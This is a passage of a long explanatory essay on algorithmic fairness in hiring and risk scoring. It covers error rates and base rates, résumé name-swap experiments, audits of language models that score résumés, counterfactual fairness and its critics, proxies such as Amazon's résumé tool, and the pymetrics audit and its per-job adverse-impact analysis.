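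Loi and colleagues also adapt Long's grading case, replacing the discussion sections with 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. Each grade is correct two-thirds of the time in both groups. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who deserved an A receive one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who did. Long could still ask whether any paper would have received a different grade if its author had belonged to the other religion, and the answer might be no. Even so, it seems much harder to tell the 100 Buddhists who deserved an A but didn't get one that they have no complaint as Buddhists than to tell Filbert that he has none as a member of section 2.

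Loi and colleagues distinguish the two cases because religion, unlike a discussion section, structures people's lives. They think a robust gap between groups that matter in this way is unfair even when something else explains it, for example if the teacher is bad at judging young students' papers and more of the Buddhists are young. They support this mainly by appealing to intuition. Hinsch finds it puzzling that a group could suffer unfairness when none of its members does, and people who share his view will want a further argument.

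### Changing one feature at a time

Whether an error or a gap is objectionable also depends on facts missing from a table of decisions and outcomes, such as whether selection helps or harms the person selected. Suppose every number stays the same, but the committee is choosing people for a compulsory transfer to an unpopular branch. With an impact ratio of 0.34, the burden now falls mostly on men, and the people wronged by the committee's mistakes are those it wrongly approved.

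The same reversal can happen with COMPAS. Long imagines officials using the scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would then mean setting a *higher* threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while equally risky white defendants were paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sandra Mayson and David Gray Grant with the similar observation that extra false positives among Black inmates seem unfair to them if they lead to incarceration, but not if they lead to helpful services. A vendor therefore can't establish that a score is fair without knowing how its clients will use it.

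Who an error harms, and how much, also matters. A wrong rejection harms the applicant, while a wrong hire usually harms the employer, though it also harms the person hired if they gave up a better job. Long shows how the size of these harms determines the threshold for hiring. If c is the harm from a wrong hire and w the harm from a wrong rejection, an employer who maximises expected value should hire anyone whose chance of being qualified exceeds c/(c + w). When a wrong hire is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 0.75. Now suppose that few other firms will consider women, so a wrong rejection harms a woman twice as much as it harms a man. The threshold for women falls to 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6.

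Long accepts different thresholds for different groups when the harms of a decision really differ between them, and he thinks pretrial detention may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities. He rejects changing a threshold merely because the base rates differ. In the job market, the approved women's 27 per cent chance would clear the threshold only if a wrong rejection counted at least about 2.7 times as much as a wrong hire. The 1991 ban on race-norming would in any case stop an American employer from applying different thresholds to different groups' test scores.

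Suppose the employer knows which 200 people are qualified but has only 50 jobs. A lottery that gives each of them a 25 per cent chance seems fair, and giving men better odds would plainly be unfair. Long thinks much of the appeal of equal error rates comes from cases like this, in which the decision-maker knows who is qualified but has too few places. He argues that an employer who is unsure who is qualified has to weigh the risk of each kind of error for each person, and cannot directly equalise the chances of the qualified.

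If the employer instead holds the lottery among the 260 people whom the committee approved, every qualified applicant has a 17 per cent chance of a job, whatever their sex. Without the 80 unqualified people in the draw, the chance would be 25 per cent. Wrongly approving someone therefore lowers the qualified applicants' chances, which it would not do if the committee were issuing an unlimited number of licences. Lippert-Rasmussen observes that prison terms, unlike jobs, are not scarce, and that fairness plausibly matters more when one person's gain is another's loss. If so, anyone who demands equal predictive value in court should demand it even more strongly in hiring.

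The reason for a difference in base rates may matter most. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), distinguishes inaccurate data about how often something happens from accurate data about a real difference. For example, police may arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same offences, in which case arrest records exaggerate the difference in offending. Long sees this as the main flaw in COMPAS. A score can be calibrated for rearrest but miscalibrated for reoffending, which is what judges want to know about.

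Now suppose that 180 of the women in the job market are qualified, the same number as among the men, but that past employers gave 160 of them junior titles for senior work. The records count those 160 as unqualified, and the committee, which relies on the records, rejects 144 of them. Including the two it rejected before, it rejects 146 of the 180 qualified women, or 81 per cent. An auditor who used the same records would still report a false negative rate of 10 per cent for both sexes. Equal error rates would then be very weak evidence of fairness, and the records would need to be fixed first.

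If the difference is real, Mayson thinks adjusting the predictions only hides it. She wants courts to respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. She also wants them to stop using predictions to justify coercion where the data can't measure the relevant risk without racial distortion. An employer has less power than a state to support people, but it could use its assessments to offer training as well as to reject people.

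Lippert-Rasmussen says that his argument does not depend on past sexism. He mentions an alternative that does, in which unequal predictive values might be acceptable in the job market because they favour the group that suffered injustice, while unequal error rates in COMPAS are objectionable because they favour the privileged group. This would explain why many people side with the committee and against COMPAS. However, he does not rely on this alternative because he is sceptical that there is a basic duty not to compound injustice.

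Injustice can also affect how well a decision-maker can judge people, because disadvantage can leave capable people with unimpressive records. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Suppose the committee judges men correctly 90 per cent of the time but women only 70 per cent of the time, because it has only assessed men's careers. It will reject six of the 20 qualified women instead of two.

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a predictive model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. The injustice is more serious when the poor performance is easy to avoid, when it stems from past injustice, or when a powerful organisation endorses the model. It is less serious when the cause is an innocent statistical artefact, which is how they explain Hedden's coins. The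 principle gives developers a reason to look for better evidence about women before they adjust any thresholds. But it does not specify how to measure performance, and in Lippert-Rasmussen's original case, whether the committee performs worse for women depends on the measure. Its error rates are the same for both sexes, but a far smaller share of its approvals are correct for women than for men.

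## Swapping names on résumés: can a controlled comparison detect discrimination?

Lippert-Rasmussen thought his imaginary hiring committee unbiased partly because changing only an applicant's sex would not have changed its decision. Researchers test real employers in roughly this way, by sending out applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex and counting the replies. Economists call this a correspondence experiment.

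The experiment aims to detect direct discrimination, meaning a difference that a protected characteristic itself makes to how someone is treated. Fabris and colleagues note that such discrimination is hard to prove because doing so requires keeping everything else about the applicants as constant as possible. American courts use a similar "but-for" test. In a 2020 ruling quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the Supreme Court described it as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

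### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

Older studies often sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same job. The actors still differed in many small ways, however carefully researchers matched them. They also knew what the study was about, which could have affected how they behaved. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) avoided both problems by using fictitious résumés instead of actors.

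They started with real résumés that people in Boston and Chicago had posted online. They replaced the schools and employers so that Boston careers became Chicago careers and vice versa, then sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality. They searched Massachusetts birth records for first names that were much more common among one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not perceive that way.

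The researchers sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. For most advertisements they sent four résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower quality, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name.

Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with Black-sounding names about 15. A white-sounding name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight additional years of experience did. Better résumés brought white applicants nearly 30 per cent more callbacks but helped Black applicants less, so the gap was wider among stronger candidates. The gap was no smaller among employers that advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers".

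The names were assigned at random, so both sets appeared on equally good résumés, apart from chance. The groups therefore had the same base rate by design, and only the names could explain a systematic gap in selection rates. Unequal selection rates usually don't support that conclusion on their own. The researchers also did not need to know how anyone would have performed in the job.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* mentions the hope that causal criteria can avoid some of the impossibility results. The name test does avoid them, since an employer can ignore names whatever the base rates are, but only because it checks for something narrower than the statistical criteria do.

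A name might also suggest social class, so employers could have been reacting to class instead of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the callbacks for each name with the average education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relationship. An address in a richer neighbourhood also helped Black applicants no more than white ones, which would be surprising if employers had mainly taken Black-sounding names as a sign of poverty. These checks make the class explanation less likely, but they cannot fully separate race from class, because the two are so closely connected in the United States.

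### Which employers discriminate?

Bertrand and Mullainathan measured an average across many employers, most of which received only a few applications. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, wanted to know which companies were responsible. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US firms, covering up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair.

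Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the Black contact rate. This implies contact rates of roughly 23 per cent for Black names and 25 per cent for white names, and an impact ratio of about 0.92, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The ratio in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment was about 0.67. The rule would have flagged the earlier result but not the later one, although both experiments found that race made a difference.

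Discrimination also varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and they expect at least 22 of those identifications to be correct.

The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The gap's standard deviation across firms was 2.7 percentage points. An auditor who pooled all the data would have concluded that men and women were treated equally, even though many applicants were not.

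Testing one employer takes a lot of applications. If responses were independent, sending 500 applications under each kind of name would give an estimated gap in response rates with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, larger than the average racial gap. Comparing applications for the same vacancy reduces this noise, but a few dozen résumés would reveal only extreme discrimination.

Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between firms, because the gaps varied little with the outside company that ran a firm's hiring website. Algorithms could still have contributed a similar gap at every firm. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later compared Kline and colleagues' data with one vendor's records to study how often the same person is rejected everywhere.

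A gap in contact rates does not reveal the employer's motive. Some employers may dislike Black applicants, while others may use race to guess how productive an applicant will be, which economists call statistical discrimination. Kline and colleagues point out that US law generally treats both as disparate treatment. Motive matters more on Eidelson's account of why discrimination is wrong. Kline and colleagues also doubt that a résumé experiment alone would win a lawsuit, although it could help investigators decide where to look for more evidence.

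### Language models as recruiters

The experiment is easier to run on software than on recruiters. A recruiter would notice if two applicants had identical careers, but a researcher can give a program the same résumé under both names and compare the results. A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so the researcher may have to repeat each comparison several times.

A 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan found that models matching résumés to job descriptions favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of tests. Audits of newer chat models have found smaller effects, often in the opposite direction.

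In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with race and sex assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimate that, at a given cut-off, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points, about the size of the racial gap that Kline and colleagues found among human-run firms.

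Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two candidates in each of 70 professions, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the candidate with a woman's name about 57 per cent of the time, and they also tended to pick whichever candidate came first. The difference between men and women almost disappeared when the models rated résumés one at a time, so the result depended on whether they compared candidates or rated them separately.

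In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how realistic job context affects bias in commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in several open models. Earlier work had suggested that instructing a model not to discriminate could remove the bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer race from other clues, such as the college a candidate had attended.

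A preference for Black or female candidates is still direct discrimination in the sense the test measures, and Title VII protects white people and men too. Lippert-Rasmussen, who gives special weight to harms to people already badly off, might consider it less serious than the reverse. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products. The sensitivity to context is probably a more lasting problem. An employer that wants to know whether its system discriminates should test it with the instructions, job descriptions and cut-offs it actually uses.

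### Passing the name test

Computer scientists have a more ambitious causal criterion. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, for someone in group a with features x:

P(Ŷ(G←a) = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(G←b) = y | X = x, G = a)

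The notation G←b means that we imagine setting the person's group to b and letting everything that depends on group membership change with it. A name swap changes only the name on the résumé. Both test how a different group would affect the decision, but they can give different results, and passing either test does not guarantee equal selection rates in a real pool of applicants.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for programming jobs, with these degrees:

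| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 20 |
| Physics | 10 | 40 |
| Neither | 30 | 40 |

One program never reads names and selects everyone with a mathematics degree. It passes the name test for all 200 applicants, yet it selects 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.33. Another program selects all the mathematics graduates, but selects physics graduates only if they have women's names. It selects 60 per cent of each sex, but switching between a man's and a woman's name on any of the 50 physics graduates' résumés would reverse the decision.

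Whether the program that ignores names is counterfactually fair depends on why fewer women studied mathematics. Suppose that interest in mathematics, on a scale from 1 to 10, is spread evenly among both sexes, but schools encourage boys and discourage girls, so men take the degree if their interest is 5 or more and women only if it is 9 or more. A woman whose interest is 6 has no mathematics degree, but would have had one if she were a man, and the program would then have treated her differently. Changing sex would also change the treatment of everyone else whose interest is between 5 and 8, so the program fails counterfactual fairness for 40 per cent of the applicants, even though it does not use their sex as an input.

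If a program could measure applicants' interest, it could be counterfactually fair by selecting everyone whose interest is at least 7, which would be 40 per cent of each sex. More generally, counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates whenever the underlying factors that determine the decision have the same distribution in both groups. Applicants for a particular job may not meet this condition, since they are not a random sample of the population.

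Selecting people by interest would also mean hiring some women who had never learned the mathematics, even if the job required it. In this model, counterfactual fairness is close to Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. The name test is closer to formal equality of opportunity, because it takes applicants as they are when they apply. An employer could reasonably accept responsibility for passing the name test but not for all of the difference that schools have made.

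### Can anyone swap only race?

Critics of the name test object that race and sex cannot be changed while everything else stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, starts from the view that race is socially constructed. On this view, slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions, rather than biology, created the racial categories Americans use, and being Black means occupying a position that this history produced. If so, race is more than skin colour or a name, and a researcher who changes only the name has not changed race.

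Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the practical difficulty with a high-school diploma. If a researcher puts the same diploma on a Black and a white applicant's résumé, an employer may take it to mean less for the Black applicant, because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. The researcher could instead name a well-known and mostly white school, but an employer might then make other assumptions about a Black graduate. An integrated school would be unusual in many cities. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that credentials cannot be presented in a race-neutral way, so giving two applicants the same résumé does not make them otherwise identical candidates.

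This objection seems stronger against how the experiment is described than against its use. An employer who discounts a Black applicant's diploma because of assumptions about Black schools treats her differently because of her race, and Title VII does not excuse that. The name test correctly detects this. But the diploma example shows that a gap cannot be attributed simply to dislike of the applicant's race.

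*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the criticism to the causal diagrams that computer scientists use. It discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 per cent of male applicants but only 35 per cent of female applicants were admitted. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the most competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A standard diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, which also affects admission. An analyst can then hold the department fixed and check whether sex still affects admission.

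This method assumes that each arrow could change without affecting the others, a property called *modularity*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this, and compare it to Catholicism. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not an effect of some separate thing called being Catholic. Individual Catholics can reject that authority, but a religion that had never had a Pope would not be Catholicism as we know it. Similarly, they write that "math is a male-y thing", meaning that the expectation that men do mathematics and women do not is part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society. We therefore cannot remove that expectation and still be talking about sex as it now exists.

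They argue that the social consequences of sex also make sex discrimination a special kind of wrong. Someone who rejects applicants with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and possibly unkind. But earlobes do not affect where people live, what they study or what others expect of them. If they did, rejecting people for their earlobes would begin to resemble discrimination by sex or race. A test that isolates sex from all its social consequences would therefore remove the facts that explain why we care about the result.

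Weinberger (2023) replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that a correspondence experiment changes a signal employers use to detect race, so it does not need to change anyone's race. The name matters only because it reliably indicates race outside the experiment. The researcher changes it to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race. If the employer's response also changes, then race affects responses through that signal.

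Weinberger adds that this is compatible with social construction. The high value people place on original paintings is a social fact. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but one could label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. This would test whether authenticity affects the price without implying that authenticity is just a label.

Researchers can sometimes test a signal's effect by hiding it instead of replacing it. Weinberger describes a study that compared the racial make-up of drivers stopped by police during the day and at night, when officers find it harder to see who is driving. An employer could similarly have its software score the same résumés with and without names. If the gap between groups changed, that would suggest the names affected the scores. No change would be weaker evidence, because the software might be getting the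 same information from elsewhere on the page.

The method works less well when many details signal a person's group. Academics restaged the first US presidential debate of 2016 with a woman playing Donald Trump and a man playing Hillary Clinton, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so this reaction doesn't show that Clinton faced no sexism. We could change the smiles too, but then it is unclear what else we should change. Kohler-Hausmann makes the same point about sending a man and a woman to job interviews in identical skirts.

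This suggests that name swaps reveal a fair amount about hiring software that reads short résumés but much less about software that scores video interviews. Changing a voice or a face in a recording would leave many gestures and turns of phrase that the software might treat differently.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can be good evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade us because most people already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve similar treatment whatever their race, not because the experiment has isolated the effect of race. Weinberger accepts that holding qualifications fixed rests on the moral assumption that considering those qualifications is not itself discriminatory. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* also allows for empirical tests of discrimination,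 but argues that they need a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

Weinberger seems right that we need some test of this kind. If we could never separate the effect of race from that of everything else about a person, we could not tell racial discrimination from an employer's dislike of one individual, and a law against racial discrimination would be hard to apply. But the critics are right that we have to justify what we hold fixed. In the programming example, the name test holds the mathematics degree fixed, so anyone who relies on the test is assuming that it is acceptable to select on the degree.

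### When is a qualification a proxy?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument to software that predicts who will be a good programmer. The software has no data on anyone's sex, but it learns that people with mathematics degrees tend to succeed. On a strong version of their view, the software still takes sex into account, because being likely to study mathematics is part of what it is to be male in our society. Most employers would call the degree a relevant qualification.

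It is easier to see something wrong in Amazon's abandoned résumé tool. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon began building software in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The company trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 it had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

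Amazon's engineers made the programs neutral towards those terms, but could not rule out that the software would discriminate in other ways. The company eventually disbanded the team, and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The encyclopedia describes four accounts of what makes a feature a proxy. Applied to a women's college and a mathematics degree, they give different results:

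| A feature is a proxy for sex if ... | Women's college | Mathematics degree |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates strongly with sex | Nearly all graduates are women, but most women went elsewhere | Only partly, since many women have one and many men do not |
| it predicts success only because it correlates with sex | Probably, if the college teaches computing as well as others do | No, if the courses teach skills the job requires |
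| past injustice explains the correlation | Partly, since other colleges used to exclude women | Yes, if schools steered girls away from mathematics |
| someone uses it in order to select by sex | Only if someone at the company meant to | Only if the employer asks for it to keep women out |

The US Supreme Court considered similar questions in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs, and almost all veterans were men. The Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because many men were not veterans either, and because nothing showed that the legislature had adopted the preference to exclude women. The answer might have been different on an account based on past injustice instead, since the armed forces had long restricted women's service.

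A developer can partly test whether a proxy predicts success only through its correlation with sex. Suppose a company rates 80 per cent of its male programmers as successful and 70 per cent of its female programmers, whichever college the women attended. If it employs 900 men and 100 women from ordinary colleges, 79 per cent of those 1,000 people count as successful, compared with 70 per cent of the women's-college graduates. A model trained without data on sex will learn to treat attending a women's college as a bad sign. The nine-point difference disappears when the developer compares women only with other women, which shows that the college predicted success only because it was correlated with sex. The developer should then ask whether the ratings are biased against women.

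A mathematics degree might well pass this test, because women who have one may make better programmers than women who don't. Passing would show that the degree carries information beyond the applicant's sex, but not that requiring it is fair. If schools steered girls away from mathematics, selecting on the degree would compound that injustice in Hellman's sense. So the degree can be a legitimate qualification on one account and a proxy on another, and calling it a proxy does not settle whether an employer may use it.

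It seems more useful to ask how much the job requires of what the degree teaches. If programmers seldom use advanced mathematics, a practical programming task could replace the degree requirement and give physics graduates and self-taught applicants a chance to show what they can do. If programmers use advanced mathematics every day, the employer has a much stronger case for requiring the degree.

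Many features are harder to classify than a degree. Reuters reported that Amazon's tool favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Changing only the applicant's name would not have revealed this. A tester would have had to suspect that the verbs signalled sex and change them too. An applicant marked down for writing "helped" instead of "executed" would have had no way of knowing.

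## pymetrics: a screening tool built to equalise selection rates

The hiring tool pymetrics scores people on how they play a set of online games. It uses neither names nor résumés, so a name swap would reveal nothing about it. Its developers try to prevent discrimination by checking, before they put a model into use, that it recommends people of each race and sex at similar rates. The company, also called pymetrics and now owned by Harver, has in effect built a statistical criterion into its product. One team of outside researchers has checked how it does this, and another has analysed the results for millions of applicants.

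### From games to a recommendation

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics builds a model. An employer explains what a job involves and how it judges performance. At least 50 of its high-performing employees in that job then play games derived from psychological studies. Everyone plays the same 12 games, and some people play four more. Nobody wins or loses the games, but the software records how people play, such as how readily they take risks or trust others. The version that Wilson and colleagues examined turned these records into 64 features.

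The employees' results serve as positive examples, and randomly chosen profiles from pymetrics' database of past players serve as negative examples. A standard algorithm then looks for the boundary that best separates the two sets.

A data scientist next tests candidate models on a third set of more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. For each model, the data scientist calculates the lowest group's impact ratio and, if it is not above 0.8, changes the model's features and tries again. The company deploys the most predictive model that passes, or none if all fail.

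Applicants who play the games receive a score from 0 to 1. The tool labels scores above 0.5 "recommend" and lower scores "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues found that it recommended an average of about 58 per cent of applicants per position. They count the rest as rejected because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read.

The company uses race to choose between models, but it scores all applicants for a job with the same model. It therefore doesn't adjust anyone's score by race, a practice known as race-norming that was banned in 1991.

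### Fifty employees as the model of a good worker

A model trained this way learns what distinguishes a firm's best employees from past players in general, which may differ from what distinguishes them from the firm's worst employees. Suppose 80 per cent of the 50 chosen employees play cautiously, compared with half of the random profiles. The model will treat caution as a sign of a good worker. But if the firm has always liked to hire cautious people, 80 per cent of its poor performers may play cautiously too, in which case caution doesn't distinguish its good workers from its poor ones.

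Employers influence the model mainly by choosing which employees play the games. If managers undervalue women's work, they may choose mostly men. The check on selection rates would stop the model from recommending far fewer women than men, but not from picking the women who play most like the chosen men. The model could reject women who would do the job well in some other way, even with equal selection rates.

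A program that recommended people at random would also pass the check. Equal selection rates are therefore not sufficient for fairness if fairness requires employers to assess people on relevant criteria, as formal equality of opportunity does. Kelly Trindel, who worked at pymetrics, wrote that compliance experts consider a procedure fair "only if" it is free of both disparate treatment and disparate impact, which makes the absence of both a necessary condition. A lottery is free of both, but a well-qualified applicant could still complain that nobody had considered her qualifications.

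Federal guidance has given employers little reason to ask whether a tool that passes the check works. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* explains that an employer must produce evidence of validity only if its selection procedure has adverse impact. An employer that keeps selection rates close together therefore generally doesn't have to show that the games predict anything.

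### What the outside auditors checked

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) stated that it "proactively" debiases each of its algorithms and compared an audit to a new car's safety test. Wilson and colleagues had carried out such an audit in 2020. The company paid for it through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to the paper they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

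The auditors received source code, records of seven completed projects and the full data for one of them. They asked five questions:

- Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could an employer get a biased model through the check by supplying corrupt data?
- Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model?
- Does the way the company prepares its data make the check misleading?

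The tool passed the audit. The code calculated the ratio correctly and did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors fed it manipulated data about employees but never got a biased model past the check unflagged. The software did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the check and uploading a model. To guard against this, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

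The question about data preparation arose because some people skip games, and pymetrics fills the gaps with the median value for all players. This could distort the results if groups play differently, and on one statistical test, men and women differed significantly on 30 of the 64 features. Other ways of filling the gaps made little difference to the impact ratio. But the differences between men and women also show that the game data contain information about sex, even though nobody enters it.

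Most importantly, the audit did not examine whether the games measure what they are supposed to measure, or whether what they measure is related to performance at work. The auditors, who were computer scientists, considered this beyond their expertise. The company showed them a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and the auditors urged it to publish the results. They had also agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

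Wilson and colleagues warned that the past players on whom pymetrics tests its models might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. Suppose a model favours risk-takers and passes the test because half of the Black players and half of the white players in the test set take risks. If a bank then advertises mainly at a few universities, the Black and white students who apply might differ in how often they take risks. The same model could then recommend one group much more often, and only data on the real applicants would reveal this.

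### One job at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained such data from pymetrics, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over their findings. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all the applications pooled together, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.525/0.583, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

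Pooling can hide a large gap. Suppose that a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 of 100 = 60% | 30 of 100 = 30% | 0.50 |
| Sales trainee | 174 of 300 = 58% | 180 of 300 = 60% | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 234 of 400 = 58.5% | 210 of 400 = 52.5% | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio is the same as the one for pymetrics, but Black applicants for the analyst job are half as likely as white applicants to be recommended. The other model's favourable results for Black sales trainees do not help these applicants.

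Pooling hides even more when groups tend to apply for different jobs. Suppose one model recommends 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants, and another recommends 40 and 30 per cent. In both, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.75. If four-fifths of the Black applicants apply for the first job and four-fifths of the white applicants for the second, the pooled rates are 54 per cent for Black applicants and 48 per cent for white ones. The vendor then appears to favour Black applicants, although both models favour white ones. In Berkeley's admissions figures, by contrast, pooling produced a gap between men and women that vanished within departments.

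The EEOC says adverse impact should be determined for each job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratios for each position, leaving out positions for which fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

Significance matters because a low ratio can easily arise by chance when numbers are small. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would have put the Black rate ahead. Bommasani and colleagues used this test:

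z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. In the EEOC's example z is about 0.5, and for the imaginary analyst job it is 4.3.

Testing hundreds of positions will also produce a few significant results by chance, even if the models treat every group alike. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They ranked the m results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. They then found the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value was no more than 0.05k/m, and accepted only the first k results. This should keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5 per cent. The guarantee is only approximate here, because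 the researchers compared each group with whichever group had done best at that position, and that group will sometimes have done best by luck.

Of the 772 positions that could be assessed for Black applicants, 136 (17.6 per cent) had adverse impact before the correction and 82 (10.6 per cent) after it. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9 per cent of all their applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of these applications would have succeeded, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Closing this gap would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5 to about 60 per cent, slightly above the white rate. In the pooled rate, better results at other positions partly offset the large gaps at these ones, much as in the two-job example.

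The tool had an adverse impact on Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent of positions. General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, emphasised that Asian applicants had the largest total shortfall, about 29,000 recommendations. Their total was larger than Black applicants' because far more Asian people applied. As a share of applications, the shortfall was 3.7 per cent for Asian applicants and 7.4 per cent for Black applicants.

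Black women sent 44 per cent of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. This is much higher than the figure for Black applicants as a whole, partly because dividing people into more groups usually raises the rate of the best-performing group and so lowers every other group's ratio to it. Overall, pymetrics recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men.

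About 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues could not count them or assess many positions. They expect that they therefore underestimated the total adverse impact. That seems right for the number of people affected, but the estimated share of positions with adverse impact could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

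The pooled figures also don't rule out adverse impact. The EEOC says that gaps too small to breach the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. It gives the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of white people. The impact ratio is 0.94, but the agencies would still find adverse impact. At pymetrics, the pooled gap is 5.8 points across roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from white applicants, which gives a z-score of about 41. Chance can't explain that gap, so whether it counts as adverse impact depends on whether it is practically significant.

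These calculations may soon lose their official basis. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its guidelines, effective January 2027. But the reasons for examining each job separately don't depend on the guidelines.

### What the gaps are evidence of

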